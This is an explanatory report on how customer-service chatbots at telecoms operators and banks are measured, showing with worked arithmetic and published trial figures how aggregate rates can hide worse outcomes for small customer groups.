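# Customer-service chatbots: finding the harm to particular groups that average results hide

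## What a support chatbot does and how its performance is counted

A support chatbot uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer a company's customers directly, by text or voice. It may also look up their records or take actions for them, such as ordering a replacement bank card. Telecoms operators, banks, shops and utilities use support chatbots for questions that would otherwise go to a call centre. They tend to judge the results by averages over all customers: the share of conversations that needed no human agent, the share of answers that contained a serious error, and the average rating people gave afterwards.

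### One billing question, step by step

"Why is my bill higher?" is an ordinary telecoms question, but it is hard to answer. EE, BT's mobile network in the UK, lists well over a dozen possible reasons on its help page, from roaming calls to an emoji that made the phone send a text as a chargeable photo message. Suppose a customer moves from a £20 plan to a £26 plan (invented prices) halfway through the billing month. Under EE's rules, the next bill can include a £10 refund for the old plan, a £13 charge for the new plan up to the bill date, and £26 for the next month in advance. That bill comes to £29, and the following one is £26. A chatbot needs both EE's billing rules and the customer's record to explain the £29 bill.

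First the firm has to establish who is asking, because otherwise the chatbot can give only general answers. EE offers its chatbot, Aimee, in the EE app and suggests that customers have their login details ready. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes secure identification as the foundation of the support chatbots at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users.

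The model next searches the firm's policy text, a library of rules and help pages. It needs this library because a language model may be able to explain roughly how phone bills work, but it can't reliably state one operator's current charges. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a library at the technology firm T-Tech, whose chatbot answers questions about a customer referral programme. The library holds 12 files, about 47,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model searches it with short keyword queries. When the team replaced the search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations, the share of answers with an unsupported, distorted or rule-breaking statement fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. Most of these errors therefore seem to have arisen after the model had the right page.

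The library explains what a part-month charge is, but to find out whether this customer has one, the model has to check the customer's records. It does this by calling tools, which are small functions that fetch one kind of data or carry out one kind of action. Nubank's card-delivery chatbot has three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, check where the card is, and order a new one. T-Tech's chatbot has seven, all read-only. For the billing question, the useful call would fetch this month's bill and last month's. Google's *Learn why your bill is higher than usual* describes a similar feature on Google Fi, its US phone service. For ten days after each bill, customers can read an AI summary of what changed since the previous month. Google warns them not to rely on it alone, because it can be wrong.

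Then the model writes the reply, though in practice these steps form a loop. After each search or look-up, the T-Tech model either makes another call or chooses to answer, ask a clarifying question, pass the conversation to a person, or end the interaction. To answer, it drafts a reply, checks the draft against the retrieved evidence and the firm's rules, and writes a final version. The check does not catch every error. Stoianov and colleagues give a constructed example in which the model finds a rule that a *status* updates within 96 hours and wrongly tells the customer that the *bonus* will arrive within that time.

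The last step in some conversations is the handoff, when the chatbot transfers the customer to a human agent. Nubank's chatbots hand off when a request falls outside their written routines, when they cannot fetch the data they need, or when confidence in the draft reply is low. EE promises that Aimee will pass on the details customers have already given, so they don't have to repeat them, but a customer who needs a person outside opening hours may wait until morning. Firms differ in what they show the human agent. In the system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, the agent sees the customer's question, the necessary context, the chatbot's attempted reply and the documents behind it.

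Older chatbots followed a script. T-Tech's previous one recognised 29 kinds of request and steered each into one of 20 scenarios written by staff. The firm could read every sentence a scripted bot might send, whereas a newer support chatbot composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody at the firm reads it before the customer does. The two kinds also fail differently. T-Tech's expert reviewers found that the scripted bot took an action unrelated to the customer's need in 17.1% of interactions, compared with 1.5% for its replacement. The rate of irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although that difference could be due to chance.

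The two kinds are harder to tell apart in telecoms than this suggests. BT has defined more than 30 separate "customer experiences" within Aimee, according to Comms Business' *BT Group deploys new AI enabled unified customer experience platform*. Which? (2026), the UK consumer organisation, finds it understandable that operators limit what their chatbots can say, given the risk of false answers, but points out the drawback. When asked "what type of broadband do I have?", Aimee replied by asking whether the customer wanted to upgrade or take out a new package.

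### Who uses them in telecoms

EE's Aimee is one of the most prominent support chatbots in the UK. *BT hands more of the reins to GenAI chatbots* (Wood, 2024) reported that it launched in late 2021 and by December 2024 was handling around 60,000 conversations a week, twice as many as two years before. At that rate, it would handle about three million a year. At the time, BT was extending it from EE's customers to its own.

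Which? classes Vodafone's chatbot, tobi, as a generative system like Aimee, meaning that it composes its own text. As of March 2026, Vodafone had not yet launched its upgraded version of tobi in the UK.

On 24 September 2026, Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* reported that the operator was trialling an AI voice agent, developed with the AI company Sierra, on calls about routine broadband faults. Callers who need more help can still speak to a person. Lumi, an AI tool the operator already had, prompts human advisers during calls and never deals with customers itself, so it is not a support chatbot. *Virgin Media UK co-parent Liberty Global adopt new AI chatbot for support* (Jackson, 2026) reported that Liberty Global, which co-owns Virgin Media O2, had announced a three-year partnership for an AI support chatbot on 23 September.

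None of these systems appears to have much control over customers' money yet. Which? found no UK telecoms chatbot that processes refunds, and operators are likely to direct customers with billing requests to a phone line.

Chatbot use is still modest. *Ofcom – 1 in 12 UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms services* (Jackson, 2026) summarises survey results that Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, published in September 2026. Of adult internet users in the UK, 23% had interacted with an AI chatbot in the past 12 months. Retailers' chatbots were the most used (11%), followed by those of financial services and utilities (8% each) and telecoms companies (6%). Separately, also 6% had used *an AI service* to resolve a telecoms issue, and a further 2% had used one to make a telecoms complaint. These figures leave out people who are not online, some of whom will still reach a voice agent when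 they phone about a fault.

### What each measure counts as success

Firms report half a dozen measures, and the names are less standard than they look.

| Measure | Formula | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | conversations closed without a human agent ÷ all conversations | No human agent took part |
| Resolution rate | conversations in which the customer's problem was solved ÷ all conversations | The conversation passes the firm's own test of "solved" |
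| Satisfaction score | sum of survey ratings ÷ number of ratings | Customers who answer the survey give high ratings |
| Transactional net promoter score | % of respondents scoring 9–10 − % scoring 0–6, on a 0–10 scale | Enthusiasts outnumber critics |
| Repeat contact | conversations followed by the same customer's return within a set time ÷ all conversations | The customer does not come back |
| Critical error rate | reviewed conversations with at least one critical error ÷ all reviewed conversations | Reviewers find no serious error |

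Automation and resolution are the two measures people most often confuse. Stoianov and colleagues distinguish them and warn that "closure does not necessarily mean resolution." Other sources are less precise. Wood's article describes Aimee's figure of about 50% as queries resolved "without human intervention", while the Which? document calls the same figure a "successful resolution rate". Nubank's self-service rate combines both measures in one number, the share of support needs resolved without escalation to a human.

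The satisfaction score covers only the customers who reply. In T-Tech's test of its new chatbot, the survey response rate was 8.8%. The mean rating was high, at 4.38, but 20.4% of the ratings were negative.

The transactional net promoter score comes from a survey straight after the contact, which asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service. The score is the percentage of "promoters", who answer 9 or 10, minus the percentage of "detractors", who answer 6 or below, so it can run from −100 to 100. Very different sets of customers can produce the same score. Among 100 respondents, 50 promoters and 20 detractors give a score of 30, as do 30 promoters and no detractors. A firm can also raise the score without improving the chatbot's answers. Gupta and colleagues observe that the score usually trades off against the self-service rate, because a firm can transfer hard cases and frustrated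 customers directly to humans and leave the chatbot the easy ones. Nubank scores its chatbots and human agents separately, so the transferred customers would not count in the chatbot's score.

The share of customers who contact support again is the closest thing to a check on whether closed conversations were finished, but it depends heavily on the time window. For T-Tech's new chatbot, it was 21.9% within 24 hours, 28.9% within 48 hours and 39.8% within five days. Some of those customers will have come back about something else.

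A critical error is one that reviewers judge serious under a written rule, so the count depends heavily on that rule. At T-Tech, assessors who did not know which system had produced a conversation marked its errors, and an error counted when at least three of five assessors chose the same category. They found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments from the new chatbot. In a separate review after launch, assessors recorded a consultation error of *any* kind in about 12% of 13,615 consultations. An "error rate" in a press release could be either kind of figure.

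### Harm, and who bears it

A safety gain is a fall in the rate of errors that can harm a customer. A chatbot could make several such errors in answering the billing question alone. EE applies an early termination charge to customers who leave with more than 30 days of their minimum term left, and a notice period charge to those with less time left or none. A chatbot that confuses the two could lead someone to stay in a contract they were nearly free to leave, or to leave and get an unexpected bill.

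A missed vulnerability is harder to spot, because every fact in the reply may be right. EE also adds a charge after two or more late payments. A customer might ask why their bill went up and mention that they have lost their job. A chatbot that correctly explains the late-payment charge and stops there has answered the question but ignored the customer's need for help with the debt.

If a customer cannot make the chatbot understand, closes the app and never tries again, the conversation raises the automation rate because it ended without a human agent. It leads to no repeat contact and probably no survey response. Unless a reviewer happens to sample the conversation, the firm counts this customer as a success or not at all.

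Complaints may not reveal much of this, because a customer has to find out that an answer was wrong before complaining about it. Comms Council UK, an industry body, told Ofcom that its members had so far seen limited evidence of complaints about AI specifically, though they were alert to confusing or incorrect chatbot advice. In *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026), Ofcom treats the current rules as sufficient for now and commits to act quickly if evidence of harm emerges.

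Such harms may not fall evenly. A group is a set of customers or conversations that share a trait which may affect how well the chatbot serves them. Examples include older people, speakers of a regional dialect, people in debt, conversations in Welsh and calls made over a bad line. A group's traffic share is the fraction of all conversations that come from it. The firm can report any measure in the table as an aggregate rate, which is one figure for all conversations, or as a breakdown by group, which gives a separate figure for each group. Can a support chatbot's aggregate rates improve while some groups get worse service, and is there evidence that this happens? If it does, what would a firm have to monitor to see it?

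## Calculating how much harm an average can hide

A chatbot's overall error rate can fall while one group's rate rises. The largest possible gap between the two rates can be calculated, and it depends mostly on how small the group is.

### The ceiling on a group's error rate

If every conversation belongs to exactly one group, the aggregate rate is the sum, over all groups, of traffic share times group rate:

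R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here R is the aggregate error rate, each s is a group's share of traffic, each r is that group's error rate, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a hypothetical operator has 96% of its conversations in English and 4% in Welsh. If the chatbot makes a critical error in 0.5% of the English conversations and 5.5% of the Welsh ones, the aggregate rate is 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5.5% = 0.7%. This is close to the English rate, even though Welsh speakers face eleven times the risk. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) also describes overall accuracy as a weighted average "dominated by its largest groups".

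No group's error rate can be negative, so no single group can contribute more than R to the sum. That means s × r ≤ R, and dividing by the share gives a ceiling:

r ≤ R ÷ s (and never more than 100%)

At T-Tech, reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the new chatbot's conversation segments. If all of those errors fell on a group with 4% of the traffic, that group's critical error rate would be 0.7% ÷ 0.04 = 17.5%. This figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and nobody has reported anything like it at T-Tech. The limit is uncertain because the reviewers saw only a sample. Stoianov and colleagues put the aggregate rate between 0.3% and 1.6% with 95% confidence, and at 1.6% the limit would be 40%.

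To accept a chatbot, T-Tech required a critical error rate below 5%. A hypothetical chatbot could make a critical error in every conversation with a group that accounts for 4% of traffic and still pass, provided that its rate for everyone else stayed below about 1%. Whenever a firm applies a threshold only to the aggregate rate, a chatbot can pass despite failing in every conversation with a group whose share of traffic is smaller than the threshold.

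Running the calculation backwards shows how large a group must be for a good average to protect it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the worst average loss over all groups of at least a given size, then look for the smallest size at which that worst case is still acceptable. With an aggregate rate of 0.7% and a limit of 5%, the simple ceiling puts that size at 0.7 ÷ 5 = 14% of the traffic. Any group at least that large is sure to be within the limit. Smaller groups have no such guarantee, and they probably include many of the groups a telecoms operator might worry about.

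The ceiling is loose because it allows for any set of conversations, including an artificial "group" of exactly those that went wrong. Li and colleagues get a tighter figure by considering only groups that chosen attributes can define, such as age, income or prompt length. They estimate the expected error for each combination of attributes, then average over the worst-served fraction. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they found that errors varied significantly between groups defined by age and race together, a pattern they did not see when they looked at each attribute separately.

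How close a real group comes to its ceiling depends on how strongly errors cluster. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) measures this by dividing the group's share of all errors by its share of the data, which equals the group's error rate divided by the aggregate rate. In the Welsh example the ratio is about 8, and the maximum for a 4% group is 25. The paper's two systems inflected Japanese verbs with about 98% accuracy, and their errors clustered in rare types of verb. Errors can therefore be concentrated in small classes even when overall accuracy is very high, though the paper's classes were types of verb, not groups of customers.

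### Old gaps, uneven gains and new harm

The same improvement in the overall error rate can hide very different changes in a group's rate. In T-Tech's trial, the share of reviewed interactions with at least one consultation error, critical or not, was 25.9% for the old scripted bot and 9.3% for the new chatbot. The table combines these two figures with a hypothetical group that makes up 5% of the traffic. T-Tech published no group rates, so every other number in the table is invented or calculated using an invented one.

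| Hypothetical case | Group, before → after | Everyone else, before → after | Aggregate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old gap persists | 50% → 18% | 24.6% → 8.8% | 25.9% → 9.3% |
| The gain misses the group | 25.9% → 25.9% | 25.9% → 8.4% | 25.9% → 9.3% |
| The group gets worse service | 25.9% → 50% | 25.9% → 7.2% | 25.9% → 9.3% |

When an old gap persists, the new chatbot is better for everybody, but the group still gets about twice as many errors as other customers. When the gain misses the group, nobody is worse off than before. The launch itself has done harm only in the bottom row. To offset that harm in the average, everyone else's rate only has to fall to 7.2%, instead of the 8.4% they would get if the group's rate had stayed the same. Nobody could tell from the aggregate which row was true. Even someone who also knew the rate for the other 95% of customers would see only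 the difference between 8.8%, 8.4% and 7.2%.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports a pattern similar to the one in the bottom row. The researchers trained three small language models to show less gender bias, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine traits, including age, religion and physical appearance. Some questions deliberately gave too little information. One described parents choosing between a male and a female teacher and asked who was a good preschool teacher. The right answer was that nobody could tell. Average accuracy on these ambiguous questions rose by 2.8% to 3.7%, depending on the model. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). When the researchers pooled the ambiguous questions with those that gave enough information, accuracy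 improved for every trait, so a breakdown by trait alone would have missed the decline. The groups here are the people the questions are about, not the people asking, so this is evidence that training can produce the pattern, but not that customers suffer from it.

Upgrading a chatbot's parts can have the same effect. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search engine with newer ones based on neural networks and checked, for each question, whether a relevant passage appeared among the first results. On 648 financial questions, the old engine found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 306, and one of the new engines did so for 462. The new engine succeeded on 184 questions that the old one had missed but missed 28 that the old one had answered with a relevant passage, for a net gain of 156. Every replacement they tried improved the total but failed on some questions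 that had worked before.

Replacing the language model carries a similar risk. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The failures are difficult to predict because they were not simply the tasks that were hardest for the old model.

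Neither study is about groups. The 28 broken questions might have nothing in common, in which case no breakdown by group would reveal the harm. The harm falls on a group if the questions share a trait, for instance if most of them came from customers who use a product's old name.

### Simpson's paradox and the handoff

So far the mix of conversations has stayed the same. If it changes too, the aggregate rate can improve even though service gets worse in *every* group. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within the individual groups.

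A handoff rule can cause an average to hide harm. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are simple and 200 are hard. The firm then installs a new version that makes mistakes more often on both kinds, but also starts handing off half of the hard conversations to human agents.

| Hypothetical example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conversations | 40 errors in 800 (5%) | 48 errors in 800 (6%) |
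| Hard conversations | 60 errors in 200 (30%) | 33 errors in 100 (33%) |
| All conversations the chatbot keeps | 100 errors in 1,000 (10%) | 81 errors in 900 (9%) |

The aggregate error rate falls from 10% to 9% because hard conversations now make up a ninth of the chatbot's work instead of a fifth. The chatbot makes 19 fewer errors, so total errors across all customers fall if the human agents get fewer than 19 of their 100 conversations wrong. But the customers who remain with the chatbot face a higher risk than before.

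The best-known real figures come from a comparison of kidney-stone treatments that *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reproduces. Overall, a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because 263 of its 350 patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 80 of the 350 who had the less invasive procedure.

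As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains, a reversal is impossible when both versions face the same proportions of each group. A large A/B test should give them nearly the same proportions, since it assigns customers at random. But handoff happens after the assignment, so two versions can receive the same mix of customers and finish different mixes of conversations. A firm that counts errors only in the conversations the chatbot finishes can therefore still see a reversal. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) reports a comparable case from online advertising. The experiment randomised people, but the system that allocated the adverts favoured the old algorithm, and people who seldom bought anything were over-represented in the new algorithm's results. The two algorithms looked about equally good overall, but the new one was better once the analysts adjusted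 for that difference.

Full reversals are probably rare in ordinary data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the chance below about 3%. That figure is a poor guide here because the simulations used random tables, whereas a firm that tunes its handoff rule changes the mix on purpose.

Handing off cases in which the chatbot has low confidence, as Nubank does, can also widen the gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied image and text classifiers that could decline to answer when unsure. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models declined more cases, but the benefit went mainly to groups that the models already served well. On one text dataset, when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst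 group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell.

This happened because the models were often confident but wrong about the worst-served group. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may come to rely on the tube that doctors insert to drain fluid from around the lung, and then miss patients who have the fluid but not yet the tube. A rule that flags only low-confidence answers can't catch these mistakes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that a model's uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so such a rule also flags some groups more often than others. With a support chatbot, some groups could wait longer, and their members who stay with the chatbot could face more undetected errors. These results come from classifiers, most of them much older than today's chatbots, so they are not a reliable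 guide to the size of the effects in chatbots.

### Splitting a change in the average

A firm that knows its group rates and traffic shares can separate the two things that move an average. Write Δ for the value after the change minus the value before it, put a bar over a quantity to mean the average of its two values, and use Σ for the sum over all groups. Then

ΔR = Σ (s̄ × Δr) + Σ (r̄ × Δs)

The first sum is the *within-group* change, or how much the average moved because groups got better or worse service. The second is the *mix* change, or how much it moved because the groups' shares of traffic shifted. The two add up exactly to the total change in the average.

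In the handoff example, the error rate rose by 1 percentage point for simple conversations, which averaged 84.4% of traffic, and by 3 points for hard ones, which averaged 15.6%. Weighting these increases by the shares gives a within-group part of about +1.3 points. The mix part is about −2.3 points, because 8.9% of the traffic shifted from hard conversations, with an average error rate of 31.5%, to simple ones, with an average of 5.5%. The two parts add up to the 1-point fall that the firm would report. A quicker check is to apply the new error rates to the old mix, which gives 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 33% = 11.4%, worse than the original 10%.

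The split does not find every kind of hidden harm. In the hypothetical case where a 5% group goes from 25.9% to 50%, the mix doesn't change, so the whole improvement of 16.6 points is within-group. The group's worsening adds 1.2 points to the overall rate, and everyone else's improvement subtracts 17.8. Because the within-group total is itself an average, the firm has to read each group's term separately.

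A difference can also be divided up in other ways. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) works on old admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, where the overall admission rate was 14.17 points lower for women than for men. It attributes +14.51 points to the numbers who applied and −28.68 points to the numbers admitted. These figures don't show whether departments treated women unfairly. Comparing men and women within each department is more useful for that, and the original researchers could not detect a bias towards men in any department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A chatbot's higher error rate for older customers might likewise come from the questions they ask, and the firm would have to break the rate down by type of question as well as by age to find out.

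A breakdown by group can itself mislead if the groups' membership changes. The average verbal score on the SAT, a US college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but it fell within every band of students grouped by school grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation: as schools marked more generously, the best students in each band moved up to the next, which lowered the average of the band they left. The 33% error rate for hard conversations in the handoff example could have a similar cause if the rule happened to hand off the easier half of them. The rise from 5% to 6% for simple conversations could not, because the chatbot kept all of those.

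### What the average gets right

This arithmetic gives only the highest rate a group could have. If the ceiling is 17.5%, the group's actual rate could be 17.5%, 0.7% or zero, so a critic would be wrong to quote the ceiling as a finding. But a firm that has never broken down its rates by group can't cite the average as evidence that its groups are fine. Only group data can show how often real chatbots come near the limit.

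Unequal rates don't prove poor treatment. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a model that does as well as possible for each group will generally not do equally well for all of them, because the best achievable result differs between groups. For example, people in debt may ask questions that are harder for anyone to answer. This is a good reason not to demand identical rates, but a much weaker objection to comparing a group's rate with its own rate under the old system, as long as the group's questions have not changed. The argument also doesn't show how much of a gap is due to difficulty, and a wrong answer about a debt does the same damage whatever caused it.

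The best argument for the average is that it counts everybody. If all errors are equally harmful, the aggregate error rate multiplied by the number of conversations is the total harm. In the hypothetical case where the group gets worse service, 10,000 conversations produce about 120 more errors for the group and about 1,780 fewer for everyone else. Refusing to launch would mean accepting 1,660 additional errors to spare the group 120. But errors may not be equally harmful. If the group's errors are missed requests for urgent help and everyone else's are irrelevant tips about the app, launching could easily increase the total harm, and the aggregate rate would not show it because it counts every error equally.

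A rival view puts the worst-off group first. Li and colleagues link their measure to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. Taken literally, the principle would rule out the launch in this example, however large the gain for the other 95%. It also sets no minimum group size, and without one the worst-off "group" is always a single customer who got a wrong answer.

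In practice, a firm can usually launch a new chatbot for some customers and not others. Sheng and Lu tested sending risky cases back to the old model. A firm could similarly keep a group that the new chatbot serves worse on the old one, if it can recognise the group's conversations and still has the old system running. In the hypothetical case, this would hold the 5% group's error rate at 25.9%, while everyone else still got the new rate of 7.2%. The aggregate rate would then be 8.1% rather than 9.3%, so even a firm that cared only about total errors would have a reason to break its results down by group.

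## Reading a published deployment result for what it leaves out

Operators publish a few aggregate rates but seldom break them down by group, so outsiders who want to know how particular customers fared have to start from the aggregates. They can learn quite a lot by asking which customers each figure leaves out.

### The T-Tech trial

T-Tech ran a careful trial of its referral chatbot and published a lot of detail about it. For eight days in 2026, Stoianov and colleagues sent 45% of eligible traffic to the old scripted bot and 45% to the new chatbot. They randomly assigned customers rather than conversations, because someone let down by one system could otherwise have come back and been sent to the other, which would have muddled the figures for both.

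| Measure | Old bot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 17,552 | 17,745 |
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Human agents' time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with a consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
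| Reviewed segments with a critical error | not reported | 0.7% |
| Mean satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey response rate | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The rise in automation is far too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 18.8 percentage points. The new chatbot also needed about half as many messages per conversation.

With the new chatbot, the share of conversations that reached a human agent fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but agents' time, averaged over all conversations, fell by only about a third, from 110 seconds to 72. Agents therefore spent an average of about 5 minutes on each conversation that reached them under the old bot and 6¼ minutes under the new one. T-Tech doesn't report this increase, but it is what one would expect if the new bot had taken the easier cases and left people with the harder ones.

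Repeat contact fell too, though the gap between the systems was smaller after five days (2.9 points) than after two (5.2 points). The paper reports the two rates only separately, so it leaves out the figure readers would most want, the share of conversations that ended without a human agent and without the customer coming back. If both rates cover all conversations, that share over five days is between 41.0% (80.8% minus 39.8%) and 60.2% (everyone who didn't return) for the new chatbot, and between 20.6% and 57.3% for the old one. The new chatbot probably did better, since it improved on both rates, but the ranges overlap, so we can't be certain from the published figures.

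The evidence on errors is stronger than most firms could offer. Reviewers drew conversations at random, mixed the two systems' cases together and didn't know which system had produced each one. They assessed 747 interactions, and the fall in the error rate from 25.9% to 9.3% is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Most of the fall came from the new system taking fewer actions unrelated to the request. The type of error closest to a missed vulnerability, failing to respond to a customer's distress or annoyance, fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, which could easily be chance.

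Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments from the new chatbot, well below T-Tech's limit of 5%. But the paper gives no figure for the old bot, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the launch reduced critical errors. The limit was also rather easy to meet. In an earlier nine-day trial, two rival versions of the chatbot made critical errors in 2.8% and 3.1% of reviewed conversations, and both passed.

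Stoianov and colleagues monitored the chatbot for about five weeks after launch. In the four full weeks, from 21 September to 18 October, automation averaged between 84.4% and 87.8%, higher than in the trial. Reviewers recorded a consultation error in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%. The trial's error rate was lower, at 9.3%, but its sample was much smaller. If about half of the 747 trial interactions belonged to each system, chance alone could put the new chatbot's true error rate anywhere from about 6% to 12%.

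The drop in the satisfaction score is harder to dismiss. The score was 4.38 in the trial and 4.08 to 4.10 in the weeks after launch. The authors describe it as stable, which is true from week to week, but the drop from the trial is about four times as large as the gap between the two systems during the trial, which was not significant. They also caution that the mix of conversations may have changed. Without results from the old bot for the same weeks, a reader can't tell whether the chatbot got worse, the questions got harder or a different set of customers answered the survey.

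### Who drops out of each count

Even in a trial this careful, every measure loses or misfiles some customers.

| Measure | Whom it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|
| Automation rate | Customers who give up count as successes |
| Repeat contact | Customers who return after the time limit, or never return because they have given up |
| Error rate from expert review | Customers outside the sample, and those whose problem fewer than three of the five assessors recognise |
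| Satisfaction score | Customers who ignore the survey |

All four rows also leave out some customers who asked about referral bonuses. The trial covered only conversations that triggered T-Tech's referral procedure, so if a customer asked in words that the firm's general routing system didn't recognise, the conversation went elsewhere. Customers with unusual spelling or phrasing are probably more likely to be left out this way, and an error rate for the chatbot would not count them.

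The survey loses by far the most people. With the new chatbot, 8.8% of conversations produced a rating and 20.4% of the ratings were negative, so the share of conversations *known* to have left the customer dissatisfied is 0.088 × 0.204 = 1.8%. That is about 320 conversations out of 17,745. The other 91.2% produced no rating. If all of those customers were satisfied, the true figure is 1.8%, and if none of them were, it is 93.0%. In general, with a response rate p and a negative share q,

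pq ≤ true dissatisfaction ≤ pq + (1 − p)

Both extremes are implausible, but the figure also varies widely under milder assumptions. The overall dissatisfaction rate would be 11% if the customers who didn't answer were half as likely to be dissatisfied as those who did, and 39% if they were twice as likely.

T-Tech could also truthfully say that negative ratings had become more common or less common with the new chatbot, depending on whether it divided by ratings or by conversations. Negative ratings made up 18.8% of all ratings for the old bot and 20.4% for the new one. But a larger share of the old bot's conversations were rated, so 1.9% of its conversations received a negative rating, compared with 1.8% for the new chatbot.

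Non-response can make the survey almost useless for a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 5% of conversations but only 2% of its conversations produce a rating. It would supply about 1% of all ratings. Even if all of those ratings were the lowest on a five-point scale, the overall mean would fall by only about 0.04. In T-Tech's trial, the two systems' mean ratings differed by almost twice that, and chance could still have produced the difference.

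### Nubank's five chatbots

Nubank publishes results for five support chatbots, each with its own task. Gupta and colleagues compared the chatbots with earlier versions in A/B tests and also with the bank's expert human agents. They measured satisfaction by the transactional net promoter score.

| Task | Chatbot's satisfaction minus human agents' | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate |
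|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Product explanation | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |

Satisfaction rose for all five, and the self-service rate rose for four. The rate fell slightly for product explanation, which the paper attributes to temporary failures in requests to the language model. Some of the gains are large partly because the starting point was low. The first card-delivery chatbot could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also track a card and order a new one, which helps explain why customers preferred them.

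The debt-management chatbot has both the biggest gain and the biggest remaining gap. It helps customers who have fallen behind on a personal loan. It checks what is overdue, calculates repayment plans of different lengths and guides the customer through them. It scored 40 points higher than its predecessor but still 23.6 points below human agents, so the predecessor was about 64 points behind, provided the human agents' score didn't change.

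This row is the nearest thing to a group result in either company's paper. The results are split by task, but practically everyone who asks for help with an overdue loan is in debt, so the row describes a group that a bank or telecoms operator ought to worry about. An average over the five tasks would have hidden this group's larger gap. The gaps average 9.6 points across all five tasks and 6.1 without debt management.

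But people in debt were much happier with the new chatbot than with the old one, so the row isn't evidence that the new one harmed them. The row resembles the first hypothetical case in the previous section, in which everybody gets better service and an old gap persists.

The cause of the gap is uncertain. The chatbot may be worse at the arithmetic or at talking to someone under stress, both of which the authors name as difficulties of this task. Human agents may have more freedom in what they can offer. The two scores may also come from different customers, because human agents get the cases that the chatbots pass on. If those cases are harder, the human agents earned their higher score on more difficult work, and the gap for equally difficult cases would be wider than 23.6 points. If customers are simply relieved to reach a person, the gap overstates the difference in the quality of the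 help.

A hypothetical example shows how much the handoffs that Gupta and colleagues warn about could raise the satisfaction score. Suppose 100 customers all answer the survey. Of 80 calm customers, 40 are promoters and 10 are detractors. Of 20 frustrated customers, 2 are promoters and 14 are detractors. The score is 42% promoters minus 24% detractors, or 18. Now suppose the firm hands off half of the frustrated customers, including 1 promoter and 7 detractors. Among the 90 who remain, 45.6% are promoters and 18.9% are detractors, so the score rises 9 points to about 27, even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

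This can't fully explain Nubank's results, because it would normally have lowered the self-service rate, which rose for four of the chatbots. But it could still have contributed. While improving the card-delivery chatbot, the team also added a feature that detects frustration and escalates early. If a chatbot solved many more calm customers' problems by itself while sending more angry customers to a person, both published figures would go up. To check, a reader would need satisfaction figures for everyone who started with the chatbot, including those who finished with a person.

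Changes in Nubank's measured errors don't closely match changes in satisfaction from one task to another. For debt management, automated checks found 3.5 points fewer failures, and satisfaction rose by 40 points. For credit limits, failures to use the customer's own account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, yet satisfaction rose by only 4.5. However, the paper reports a strong correlation between measured errors and satisfaction across successive versions of the card-delivery chatbot. That is good evidence for using the checks to compare versions of one chatbot, but not for using satisfaction to judge correctness across tasks.

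The paper gives no survey response rates, numbers of ratings or margins of error for the satisfaction scores. T-Tech's figures show how much response rates can matter.

### Resolution rates in telecoms

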